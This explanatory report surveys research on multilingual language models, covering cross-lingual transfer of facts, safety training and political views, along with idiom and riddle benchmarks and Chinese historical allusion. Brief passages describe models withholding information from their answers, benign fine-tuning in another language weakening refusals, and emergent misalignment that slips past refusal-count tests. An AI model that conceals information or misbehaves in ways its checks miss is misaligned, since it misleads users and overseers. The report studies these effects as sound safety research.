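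DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, which offers another way to look for withheld information. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the reasoning with the answer on 99 frequently censored subjects. In nearly every case, the reasoning contained more words related to the subject. This suggests that the model leaves information out of its answers, but the reasoning may repeat words from the question, and counting words doesn't show which facts the answers omit.

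### How much the internal evidence can support

Researchers tested the claims about shared concepts in Claude and shared refusal across languages by changing something inside a model, and the output changed as they had predicted. The evidence for Llama 2's lean towards English and for models' recognition of political subjects is mainly observational. A pattern observed inside a model may not affect its answer. In a small trial, for example, Frank found an internal direction for gender stereotypes, but altering it didn't change the model's behaviour.

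Interventions can also mislead, because strengthening a feature can show that it influences what a model writes about without showing how often it shapes an ordinary answer. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and another for American exceptionalism. When the researchers strengthened each feature on questions about other countries, the first made the model write about the "Communist Party" and the second made it produce claims about American exceptionalism.

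Lindsey and colleagues report that their tracing method gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of prompts, and they published successful cases. The method also can't show how attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, determines which information gets moved. One important step in the "small" example, from oppositeness to largeness, happens in this untraced part of the computation.

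Small samples have already produced wrong results in this field. Using eight pairs of prompts, Frank first estimated a similarity of 0.83 between political and safety directions in 01.AI's Yi model, but the estimate fell to 0.06 with 120 pairs. In a first test with eight questions of each kind, Moonshot's Kimi K2 refused sensitive questions about China 88 percentage points more often than matching questions about Western countries, but the gap fell to 9 points with 32 of each.

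Most of the models were also small. Frank's models had between 3.8 and 9.4 billion parameters, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B has about 40 times as many as the largest. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) later traced refusals in three small models to a few components, but changing a single component had only a small effect. In four pairs of models from the same family, the effect was smaller in the larger model.

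## Which trained behaviours carry over from one language to another

A developer that trains a model in English to refuse dangerous requests hopes it will also refuse them in Hindi. When knowledge or behaviour learned in one language carries over to another, researchers call it cross-lingual transfer. Features shared between languages make transfer possible but don't guarantee it. Researchers measure transfer by training a model in one language and testing it in others. In these experiments, facts, safety behaviour and value judgements have transferred to different degrees.

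### Facts

Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages. A model can be consistent without being accurate, because it can make the same mistake in every language. Comparing only the model's first choices misses near agreement, as when its first choice in English is a close second in Greek. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) therefore proposed a score called RankC, which compares whole rankings of possible answers.

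For each question, the model ranks the same N candidate answers in both languages. P@j is the proportion of the top j candidates that the two rankings have in common. The score for one question is a weighted sum of these proportions:

score = w₁ × P@1 + w₂ × P@2 + … + w_N × P@N

The weight for position j is e^(N−j) divided by the sum e^(N−1) + e^(N−2) + … + e^0, where e is about 2.718. Each position therefore counts about 2.7 times as much as the next one down. RankC is the average score over all questions.

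In the paper's worked example, a model has to name the original language of the film *The Godfather*, with three candidates.

| Position | Asked in English | Asked in Spanish | P@j | Weight | Weight × P@j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Italian | Italian | 1/1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | English | Russian | 1/2 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 3 | Russian | English | 3/3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The score is 0.67 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.88. The correct answer is English, so the model is wrong in both languages but highly consistent.

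With about ten candidate answers per question, a model that always makes the same first choice in two languages scores at least 0.63. The three main models in the 2023 study averaged between 0.25 and 0.32. Newer models do only somewhat better. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores between English and other languages of 0.35 for Gemma 3, 0.39 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.42 for Aya Expanse on the same kind of factual question. A model that scores 0.39 can have made the same first choice on at most about 62% of the questions (0.39 / 0.63). These models have only four to eight billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may be more consistent.

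The same three models scored between 0.58 and 0.67 on two multiple-choice tests. Part of that difference comes from the formula, because two random rankings of four options score about 0.38 on average, compared with 0.16 for ten options.

Training can make a model's answers more consistent across languages. The most reliable method in the 2026 comparison trained a model to rank candidate answers in the same order in every language, without telling it which one was right. Consistency on the factual questions rose to about 0.55 in all three models, and accuracy rose by 13 to 20 percentage points. The improvement carried over poorly to other tests unless the answers had a similar format. The models had apparently learned to answer one type of question consistently, without their knowledge as a whole becoming much more consistent.

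The 2023 study also tested whether a change made to a model in English carries over to other languages. The researchers edited the parameters of BLOOM-3b, an open-weight model, so that it would complete the English sentence "Steve Jobs worked for" with "Microsoft". They then tried the sentence in four other languages. The table shows the probability of "Apple", the correct answer, as a share of the combined probability of "Apple" and "Microsoft".

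| Language | RankC with English | Apple, before the edit | Apple, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Spanish | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Vietnamese | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Hungarian | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Greek | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The false fact spread to Spanish and Vietnamese but barely to Hungarian and Greek. Five other edits showed a similar pattern, although answers in Hungarian and Greek changed more after some of them. Six edits to one small model are not much evidence, but they suggest that a correction made in English could leave the old answer in place in some other languages.

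### Toxic text and dangerous requests

In 2024, Li, Yong and Bach showed in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* that safety training only in English can reduce toxic output in other languages. They used 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation, and trained models to prefer the harmless one. They then gave the models openings likely to provoke toxic text in 17 languages and collected 25 continuations of each. Before training, mGPT, a small multilingual model, produced at least one toxic continuation for 46.8% of these openings, compared with 3.9% afterwards. For Llama 3, with eight billion parameters, the rate fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. The reduction in mGPT was smallest in Hindi, Korean and Czech.

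Li and colleagues note that earlier studies found much less transfer when models were trained to refuse malicious instructions, even from English to Chinese. One plausible reason is that a model can avoid producing abuse by steering away from certain words and themes, but has to understand what the user wants before it can refuse a request.

Safeguards have generally been weaker in languages with little training data. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) measured part of the current gap by training a probe to recognise harmful requests from a model's internal activations in English and then applying it to other languages. The probe worked almost perfectly in all nine languages when the harmless requests came from an unrelated collection, which made them easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. Balani and Panda then replaced them with harmless requests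 that resemble harmful ones, as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program resembles a threat.

The score is the probability that the probe rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. In Qwen2.5-7B, the harder test lowered the score by 0.003 in English, 0.017 in other well-resourced languages, 0.042 in languages with a moderate amount of text and 0.276 in those with little, where it fell from about 0.98 to roughly 0.70. Checks on translation quality suggest that bad translation isn't the main cause. These figures measure how well a signal from English separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and a model's actual refusals could vary more or less across languages than the scores do.

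Tests of behaviour also show a gap. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, after safety training in well-resourced languages only, still gave unsafe answers to 5.88% of prompts in one multilingual test and 23.39% in another. Adding training text in less-resourced languages made the transfer more stable. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, cites earlier work in which training on human ratings cut harmful output by about 45% in well-resourced languages but only 20% in poorly resourced ones.

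Wang and colleagues found that refusal works almost the same way inside a model in many languages, but this may not extend to the least-resourced ones. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that the internal direction for refusal in English generally had near-zero or negative similarity to the corresponding directions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The Swahili direction was partly aligned with the English one in Llama but pointed the other way in Mistral and Qwen 2.5.

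### When harmless training weakens safeguards

Many organisations fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further for their own purposes. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the language used for fine-tuning affects safety. They wrote 1,000 harmless examples in English with the help of a model and translated them into eight languages, including Chinese, Hindi, Irish and Tagalog. They then fine-tuned six small models from Google, Meta and Alibaba in one language at a time, and gave them 440 harmful requests in English and in the training language.

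Training Gemma-3-4B on English examples barely changed how often it complied with harmful requests in English. After training on a Portuguese translation of the same examples, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. But training it in languages other than English generally made it comply less often in English, so testing only in English could have made the retrained models look safer than the original.

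Every version of Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, complied more often in English, whichever language it had been trained in, but compliance in the training language rose only for the versions trained in English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish. Changes in general ability did not consistently explain these results. Hawkins and colleagues used a training setting that changes models quickly, which may have exaggerated the effects, though a milder setting also changed the models' safety. All the models had four billion parameters or fewer.

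### Political and moral preferences

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, directly tested whether political views carry over. They used statements from English-language party manifestos to make two training sets of 20,000 examples each. The preferred response to each statement was left-wing in one set and right-wing in the other. They trained Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 on each set, then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian.

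The models' opinions moved by almost the same amount in all five languages, although every training example was in English. The shift to the right was larger than the shift to the left, because both models had started on the left. Most issues showed no significant difference between languages in either model, but Llama showed one on the welfare state. When the models wrote opinionated summaries instead of responding to agree-or-disagree statements, the versions trained to the right still leaned left on most subjects, though less strongly. Responses to such statements may therefore exaggerate how much the training would change ordinary writing.

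This result is compatible with the large differences between Chinese and English answers about China, because a shift can transfer between languages without removing a gap that was already there. Suppose a model scores +20 for favourability to a government in Chinese and -20 in English, and later training adds 10 points in both languages. The shift has transferred completely, but the gap is still 40 points. Weeber and colleagues also tested only Western languages with plenty of training text, and they warn that results might differ for Chinese or Arabic.

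There is less evidence for non-Western languages. Weeber and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Choenni and colleagues fine-tuned a model in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian and tested whether the cultural values it expressed changed in twelve languages. The training language had only a small effect, and training in several languages at once best preserved the differences between cultures.

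*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) used English data to train models towards the values of particular cultures, then gave them World Values Survey questions in those cultures' languages. Llama models improved more than Qwen models. Qwen2.5-7B didn't improve in English, but its accuracy at predicting individual people's answers rose by 1.43% in the other languages. This gain could easily depend on the details of the test, since it is small and didn't appear in the language used for training.

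A model's moral judgements can still differ by language after training. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' judgements with people's and found that the models matched people most closely in English, even when the human judgements had been collected in Chinese. This looks more like a general weakness outside English than a reflection of local values, which should have made Chinese the closest match for the Chinese judgements. Translation errors alone don't explain the pattern.

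### Narrow harmful training

Training a model in a narrow bad habit can also affect how it behaves on unrelated subjects. Betley et al. (2026, *Nature*) describe models that learned to write insecure code and then behaved badly in other areas, an effect known as emergent misalignment. These models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a test that counts refusals could miss the change.

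*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, a paper presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tested whether bad behaviour learned from English text carries over to other languages. The models tested were from Tiny Aya, a family with 3.35 billion parameters. After training on harmful English text, they behaved badly in all eight languages tested, including Turkish, Hindi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. The effect was strongest in languages whose representations inside the models overlapped most with a direction associated with the bad behaviour.

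Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. For instance, models had seemed to recover quickly when trained on good examples, but most of that recovery disappeared once the researchers controlled for response length. A difference between languages could have a similarly trivial cause, since the same answer takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

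### What predicts transfer

The best-supported predictor of whether a model gives the same factual answers in two languages is how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the languages share. In the 2023 study of 53 languages, token overlap correlated with consistency at 0.61 to 0.65 in three models, while how closely the languages are related correlated at only 0.28 to 0.40. Russian and Ukrainian, which share an alphabet and many tokens, were the most consistent pair in BLOOM-3b. But on a question whose Russian and Ukrainian versions shared few tokens, the model correctly answered in Russian that David Cameron worked in London and wrongly answered in Ukrainian that he worked in Moscow.

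A shared alphabet isn't enough for an edit to carry over, however. The edited fact about Steve Jobs hardly carried over to Hungarian, which uses the Latin alphabet. BLOOM's official training languages did not include Hungarian or Greek, so a lack of training text may explain the result better than the alphabet does.

For safety, the amount of training text in a language seems to matter most, but it has several effects. A model trained on little Hausa, for example, splits Hausa words into many short tokens and represents their meaning less precisely. Balani and Panda found that this splitting explained only part of the weaker recognition of harmful requests. Li and colleagues found that a more direct predictor was sentence retrieval, which tests whether a model's internal representation of a sentence lies closest to that of its translation. The better a model matched sentences in a language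 to their English translations, the more its toxicity in that language fell after English training.

Making a model larger doesn't reliably help behaviour carry over between languages. Among BLOOM models, a fivefold increase in parameters improved accuracy but raised consistency by only about two percentage points. However, these models had at most three billion parameters, and Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller model does, which suggests that size may help. Li and colleagues found that toxicity fell less in larger models, but they retrained under 2% of the parameters in those models and all of them in the smallest, so their comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

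More training examples also bring diminishing returns. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) used a model's English-trained preferences to train it in Spanish, Russian, German and French. With 1,000 prompts, the model's average win rate against a reference model rose by 7.72 percentage points. Increasing the number of prompts to 5,000 added only another 1.24 points, and the results in French showed signs of overtraining.

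### Translated training examples

Developers rarely have enough good training examples in every language, so they often translate English ones. *MPO* (2025), which presents a method for multilingual safety training, compared examples from three translation systems of different sizes. The results of existing methods varied considerably with translation quality, and these methods did not reliably keep models safe even with the best system. Improving the quality of the examples helped far more than increasing their number.

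Training on translated data can still work better than training in English alone. In a small experiment on BlueDot's blog, *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, a model trained on translated safety reasoning often did better than one trained only in English, even on English tests, though the results for Hindi were uneven. This is weak evidence, but it fits the finding in *Who Bridges Safety?* that a wider range of languages makes transfer more stable.

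A fluent translation can still carry the assumptions of the original. *Pak3H* (2026), a benchmark written for Urdu speakers, cites Okapi, a project that generated 158,000 instructions in English and had ChatGPT translate them into 26 languages. A translated request for wedding advice, for example, may be in perfect Urdu and still assume that the couple chose each other and will pay for the wedding themselves. A model trained on thousands of such requests learns to make the same assumptions when it answers in Urdu, even when they don't fit the person asking.

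Standard tests may not reveal this problem, because many of them are translations too. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which offers pretraining text translated into 36 languages, found that questions in common benchmarks resembled this text more than they resembled web text in each language. It therefore advises caution about the higher scores of models trained on the translated text.

### Why more transfer isn't always better

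The mechanism that lets a Hindi speaker benefit from English safety training can also bring the English raters' views on politics or family life into Hindi answers. A developer that wants the safety benefit without those views has to decide which answers should be the same everywhere. The boiling point of water clearly should be, and so should a refusal to help with a bombing. Advice on whether to leave a tip should vary, as noted in the 2026 comparison of consistency methods, because the answer is usually yes in the United States and no in Japan.

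That comparison also tested whether training for consistency erases such differences. The questions didn't name countries, so the models had to infer the relevant place from the language and context. When the models chose from a fixed list, the training did not systematically worsen their answers about local customs. When they answered freely, overall accuracy stayed about the same, but it sometimes fell slightly in languages other than English. The risk therefore looks modest for factual questions about customs.

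It could be greater for opinions, which have no correct answers that would reveal a loss. In Weeber and colleagues' experiment, the untrained models already gave much the same political answers in all five languages, although surveys show that public opinion differs between the countries where those languages are spoken. Strong transfer could have made the answers similar, but so could similar training text in each language.

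*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) proposes a way to separate these explanations using Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. A model's Danish answers should resemble the views of Danes if its values come from pretraining text, but be closer to American views if they come from post-training done mostly in English. Hawkins and colleagues cite the study as evidence that better command of a language doesn't necessarily bring a model closer to its speakers' values. But answers that resemble American views wouldn't prove that post-training was responsible, since much of the pretraining text is also American. A stronger test would compare the same model's Danish answers before and after post-training in English.

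## Tests of idioms and proverbs

Facts, refusals and political leanings can carry over from English into other languages to some degree, but an idiom often has no English counterpart because its meaning comes from a story or a habit of speech that belongs to one language. A model can therefore get an idiom's meaning wrong even when it can define every word in it.

The best-known Chinese idioms are chengyu, fixed expressions that usually have four characters. *Phun-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models handle the sounds of Chinese, describes them as a concise way to express cultural meanings and moral lessons. One of its examples is 刻舟求剑, literally "to carve a mark on the boat to seek a lost sword". People use it to describe someone who foolishly sticks to a method after circumstances have changed, but none of the four characters means "foolish" or "change".

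The form of a chengyu is fixed too, so a speaker can't replace or rearrange its characters. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) gave models scrambled four-character expressions to put back in order. The models did better on common idioms but still often failed. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 recovered the idiom, but Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B produced a fluent literal phrase instead.

Many chengyu also praise or blame someone, and their wording can mislead. The characters of 惨淡经营 suggest a business in a miserable state, but the idiom praises a person who keeps going through hardship, so a model that misreads it also misjudges the person.

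### Mending the pen after the sheep are lost

The four characters of 亡羊补牢 mean "lose", "sheep", "mend" and "animal pen". Even this literal reading requires some knowledge of classical Chinese, because in modern Chinese the first character usually means "die" and the last often means "prison".

The idiom goes back to *Strategies of the Warring States*, a collection of political anecdotes compiled around the first century BC. The minister Zhuang Xin warned the king of Chu that he would lose his capital because of his court's extravagance. The king dismissed the warning, and Zhuang left the country. Within months the rival state of Qin had taken the capital. The king sent for Zhuang and asked what he could still do. Zhuang quoted a common saying that it is not too late to call the dog when you see the hare, or to mend the pen when sheep have gone. He pointed out that Chu still had a great deal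 of land.

The saying was therefore an encouragement, and it still is. *Chengyu-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) says it means that it is never too late to try. People typically use it about fixing a problem after a loss to prevent the same loss from happening again.

The Chinese proverb 亡羊补牢 ("mending the pen after losing a sheep") has almost the same image as the English proverb about shutting the stable door after the horse has bolted, but the opposite message. Shutting the stable door is pointless because the horse has gone, whereas the Chinese farmer still has other sheep to protect. If a manager in Shanghai uses 亡羊补牢 about a colleague who set up backups after losing a week's work, the manager means that the colleague did the right thing. Translated literally, the remark sounds like a complaint that the backups came too late. "Better late than never" would keep the approval but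 lose the idea of preventing another loss.

### Chengyu-Bench

Fu and colleagues tested eight models on 2,937 examples covering 1,765 common Chinese idioms (chengyu). In the first task, with 540 examples, the model sees an idiom on its own and judges whether its connotation is positive or negative. In the second, with 572 examples, it judges whether a sentence uses an idiom correctly. In the third, it fills 1,825 gaps in long passages without being given options, listing five idioms for each gap in order of confidence.

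The second task requires more than knowing whether an idiom is positive. One sentence describes the products at a trade fair as 浩如烟海, "as vast as a sea of smoke". The idiom has the right tone and conveys a huge quantity, but the sentence is wrong because the idiom applies only to books and documents. Another sentence uses 蠢蠢欲动, "to stir restlessly and be eager to move", to describe students who want to study journalism. This is wrong because the idiom implies that they are plotting something.

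The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the gaps, it counts only the model's first choice.

| Model | Positive or negative | Correct use | Filling the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98 | 83 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97 | 75 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | 74 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 71 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97 | 66 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95 | 62 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96 | 57 | 25 |
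| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95 | 55 | 15 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 | |

Every model could tell praise from blame, but two were little better than chance at recognising correct use. Fu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's models did well because of their richer Chinese training text. That may be true, but Qwen is also Chinese and came second to last on correct use.

The three scores aren't fully comparable. Removing neutral idioms and telling the models not to answer "neutral" made the first task easier. The second task may have contained an unintended clue, because most of the correct sentences came from ordinary online text and the incorrect ones from exam and teaching materials. The third was scored more strictly, because only the idiom in the original passage counted as correct, even if another would have fitted. Gemini 2.5 Pro included the original idiom among its five suggestions 61%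 of the time.

DeepSeek-R1 made about 96 mistakes on the correct-use task. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted them by cause and attributed 57.3% to misunderstanding the idiom's basic meaning. Gemini had done worse than DeepSeek-R1 on the task, but it was given the correct answers when it sorted the mistakes.

All eight models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and there seem to be no published Chengyu-Bench scores for models released in 2026. Current models may do much better.

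### More recent models and literal meanings

*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, on idioms in 18 languages, with 300 idioms in Chinese. Each idiom appeared in a sentence and in a short dialogue, and where possible the researchers also wrote versions that used the same words literally. The models chose the meaning from four options.

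In Chinese, Japanese and Russian combined, GPT-5.2 chose correctly 97.0% of the time when the phrase was an idiom and 35.2% when it was literal. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.6% and 40.2%. Either model might therefore answer a literal question about mending a sheep pen as if it were about second chances.

The researchers wrote the answer options to fit the dialogues, so some of the literal options may not match the sentences. That can't explain much of the gap, because GPT-5.2's overall score in these three languages was only two points higher in dialogues. In Russian, native speakers scored 99% on a sample, while the best commercial model scored 65%. The researchers didn't test Chinese speakers.

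The high scores for idioms are consistent with the weaker results in Chengyu-Bench, because picking a meaning from four options is easier than spotting misuse. Results for new expressions also depend on the task. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 recent Chinese coinages, such as 886, which sounds like "bye-bye" when read aloud. Most models defined fewer than 40% of them correctly. For some types, models that could explain an expression still gave a paraphrase instead of the original words behind it.

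### Memory and reasoning in Chinese riddles

A model may score well on famous idioms only because it has seen them explained many times. Hu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization*, tried to separate memory from reasoning using xiehouyu, two-part sayings that work like riddles. The speaker gives the first part and often leaves the listener to supply the second. For example, "Confucius moves house" leads to "nothing but books", since a scholar owns little else. In Chinese, "nothing but books" sounds the same as "nothing but losses", so people say it of someone who keeps losing at games.

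The researchers took 900 xiehouyu from a dictionary, and linguistics students wrote new ones that no model could have seen. Three of the researchers removed the unreasonable new ones, leaving 243, all of which depend on words that sound alike. Models and more than 100 native speakers chose the answer to each riddle from four options. The table compares the new riddles with dictionary riddles of the same kind that few native speakers knew.

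| Percentage correct | Rare dictionary riddles | New riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 71.5 | 68.6 |
| Six Chinese models, average | 90.6 | 67.0 |
| Six American models, average | 82.7 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.8 | 64.9 |
| Doubao-Seed 2.0 | 95.5 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2 | 72.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.1 | 83.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.4 | 92.6 |

People did almost equally well on the old and new riddles, so the new ones weren't much harder. The Chinese models' scores fell by about 24 points on the new riddles, which suggests that they had memorised many of the old answers. The Chinese models also wrote 41% more text, including their reasoning, on new riddles than on rare old ones, while the American models wrote about the same amount on both. The likely reason for the difference is that the Chinese models were trained on much more Chinese text, but Hu and colleagues point out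 that the two groups also differ in size and openness.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24 points higher than native speakers on riddles that were new to everyone. This is strong evidence that a model can work out some Chinese wordplay without having seen the answer. But the students based most of their riddles on existing ones, so the result doesn't prove that the model reasoned from scratch. In one student's riddle, a nephew holding a shield "defends his uncle", which sounds like "defends the old", meaning conservative. The dictionary has a riddle about a nephew with a lantern that uses the same pun on "uncle" and "old", so a model that has memorised it already has part of the answer.

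The study's other two experiments used older models. In one, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-max and Kimi K2 explained why a riddle's answer fitted. They sometimes missed the pun and invented another, claiming that two words sound alike in some dialect. In the other, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote riddles. Three of the researchers judged fewer than half of the models' riddles reasonable, compared with three quarters of the students' riddles.

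### Understanding and appropriate use in Arabic

Understanding an idiom means knowing what it conveys when someone else uses it, while using it appropriately means choosing it for a situation it fits. Chengyu-Bench tests these two abilities on different sets of idioms, so differences between the idioms could explain some of the gap between its scores. *Beyond Understanding* (Attia, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by testing both abilities on the same 150 Egyptian Arabic idioms.

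In the understanding task, a model chose between a correct and an incorrect explanation of each idiom. In the usage task, it read a sentence with the idiom missing and chose between two idioms to complete it. Average accuracy across 22 models was 78.5% for understanding and 64.5% for usage, where guessing would give 50%. Stronger models also scored lower on usage, with GPT-4o at 95.3% for understanding and 84.0% for usage, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 95.3% and 85.3%. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier.

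The wrong options may account for part of the gap. GPT-4.1 wrote the incorrect explanations, while a native speaker chose the incorrect idioms to be plausible, so the idioms may have been harder to rule out. However, the models also failed on different idioms in the two tasks, which suggests that understanding an idiom and using it are partly separate skills.

In the same study, models chose the right explanation for 90.9% of English proverbs, 86.6% of Arabic proverbs and 76.3% of the full set of Egyptian idioms. When the researchers removed the last word of each proverb, the models supplied it for 75.4% of the English proverbs but only 10.7% of the Arabic ones. The models evidently understood many Arabic proverbs without remembering their exact wording.

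### Can a misread idiom change a judgement?

Tests of idioms and proverbs measure competence, so one misread idiom does not show what a model values. Such mistakes are relevant to values if they change what the model praises, blames or recommends.

Translation provides the most direct evidence that misreading an idiom can change the judgement a sentence expresses. For *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025), native speakers checked 900 English translations of sentences containing Chinese idioms, 100 from each of nine systems. The best system, GPT-4, made errors in 28% of cases. In one sentence, the idiom 身无长处 means that the speaker lives in poverty, but a system translated it as "I have no merits in this life", turning a statement about money into a judgement of the speaker's worth. Some Chinese readers might make the same mistake, because the last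 two characters normally mean "strong points". Yang and colleagues don't report how often errors changed a judgement in this way, and newer systems probably make fewer errors.

Human evaluators in *Be My Cheese?* (2025) found that models often translated English puns and idioms too literally, so the text lost its humour or persuasiveness. Translations into Mandarin were among those most often stiff or confusing.

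Models can also get moral judgements wrong. Chengyu-Bench records an error with 心照不宣, an unspoken understanding between people. The benchmark treated the understanding as neutral, while the model interpreted it as collusion in wrongdoing. The benchmark's first task left out idioms like this, whose connotation depends on the situation, so the scores above 95% don't show that models judge them reliably.

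Attia and colleagues allowed "neutral" as an answer, and the models they tested did worse on connotations. The best one agreed with native speakers on 85.6% of the Egyptian idioms, even though this counts only idioms on which all three annotators had agreed. The models' average score was 22 points higher when they were given an explanation of the idiom instead of the idiom itself. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from understanding the phrase rather than judging the conduct it describes. The annotators disagreed on about 31% of the idioms and 47% of the Arabic proverbs, so there isn't always one correct judgement for a model to match.

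Misunderstanding an idiom could plausibly affect a model's advice, but none of these tests measured that. Suppose a woman writes in Chinese that she neglected her father for years and now wants to 亡羊补牢 (literally "mend the pen after losing sheep", meaning to put things right before more harm is done). A model that thought she was saying it was too late might console her when she wanted suggestions for what to do. This mistake is probably rarer in a real conversation than in a test, because the rest of her message would show what she meant. In the Arabic study, presenting the idiom in a sentence raised average understanding from 78.5% to 89.2%.

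### Moving a proverb into another language

A model could also replace a local proverb with a foreign one that teaches a slightly different lesson. Attia and colleagues give the example of an Egyptian proverb that warns against selling water in the village of the water-sellers, meaning that you shouldn't try to outsmart experts. An English speaker might instead use "carrying coals to Newcastle", which has a similar image but means only that the effort is pointless, without the warning against arrogance.

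*Same Lesson, Different Story* (Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes in short stories that four open-weight models wrote from 414 proverbs in 15 languages, not including Chinese. Each story based on a proverb in its original language was paired with one based on a translation. The overall meaning mostly survived, but different characters often held power or took the active role in the story based on the translation.

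This evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers measured power by how close a character's description was to words such as "leader" or "victim" in a language model's internal representation, which is a crude guide to how a reader would see the character. They also chose their examples of changed stories partly because the changes were large. Even proverbs that the researchers treat as equivalent can criticise different people. They match "He who does not know a falcon will roast it" with "You never miss the water till the well runs dry", but the Arabic proverb criticises a person too ignorant to recognise something valuable, while the English one describes a failing that everybody shares.

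Two Persian tests examine the substitution more directly. *MasalBench* (2026) asks models which of two English proverbs matches a Persian one, and *FFE-Hallu* (2026) checks whether models invent Persian idioms when they translate from English. Both ask for an equivalent, so neither measures how often a model brings in a foreign proverb without being asked. Some models lean towards English internally, and training uses translated English examples, which makes unprompted substitution plausible but does not demonstrate it. MasalBench also leaves out Persian proverbs that have no clear English equivalent, for which an English substitute would be most likely to change the lesson.

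## Historical allusions and coded political speech

A historical allusion mentions a past person, event or text to convey something the words don't state. A dictionary can explain an idiom like 亡羊补牢, but not what a writer means by mentioning a sixteenth-century official, because that depends on who is writing, when and for whom. A harmless remark about history can therefore sound like an attack on the government a few years later.

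A political allusion leaves readers to complete a comparison. For example, a writer might describe a ruler who punished an honest adviser, without mentioning any present-day leader. Readers who know of a similar case in their own time work out which leader is meant and apply the criticism to him. If questioned, the writer can truthfully say that every sentence is about the past.

The Chinese expression for this practice is 借古讽今, "to use the past to satirise the present". Writers used the past as cover long before the People's Republic. In the ninth century, the poet Bai Juyi began a famous poem about a Tang emperor's love affair by calling him an emperor of the Han, a dynasty that had ended almost six centuries earlier.

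### A play about a Ming official

The best-known modern case is *Hai Rui Dismissed from Office*, a Beijing opera that the historian Wu Han completed in 1961. Hai Rui (1514–1587) was a Ming dynasty official who went to prison for criticising the emperor and later became a model of honesty. In the play, he returns unjustly seized land to peasants and loses his post.

Mao Zedong himself had urged party leaders in April 1959 to learn from Hai Rui and tell the truth. Officials were then reporting false production figures during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for collective farming and rapid industrial growth. That summer, the defence minister Peng Dehuai criticised the campaign at a party conference in Lushan, and Mao purged him. After that, praise for an official who had lost his post for speaking up had an obvious parallel in Peng's case.

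The critic Yao Wenyuan attacked the play in *On the New Historical Play "Dismissal of Hai Jui"* (1965), which appeared in a Shanghai newspaper on 10 November and in the *People's Daily*, the party's national newspaper, on 30 November. Yao treated the return of land to the peasants as a call to break up the people's communes and restore the landlords' power. According to Sinica Podcast's *This Week in China's History*, he accused Wu of bending history to destroy Mao Zedong Thought.

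Yao didn't mention Lushan directly. Mao made that connection in December 1965, when he told a party meeting that "Peng Dehuai is Hai Rui", which implied that the emperor was Mao. Wu denied that Mao was the play's hidden subject. Peng Zhen, the mayor of Beijing, objected that Wu had no ties to Peng Dehuai. Neither defence worked, and the dispute became one of the opening events of the Cultural Revolution. Wu died in prison in 1969.

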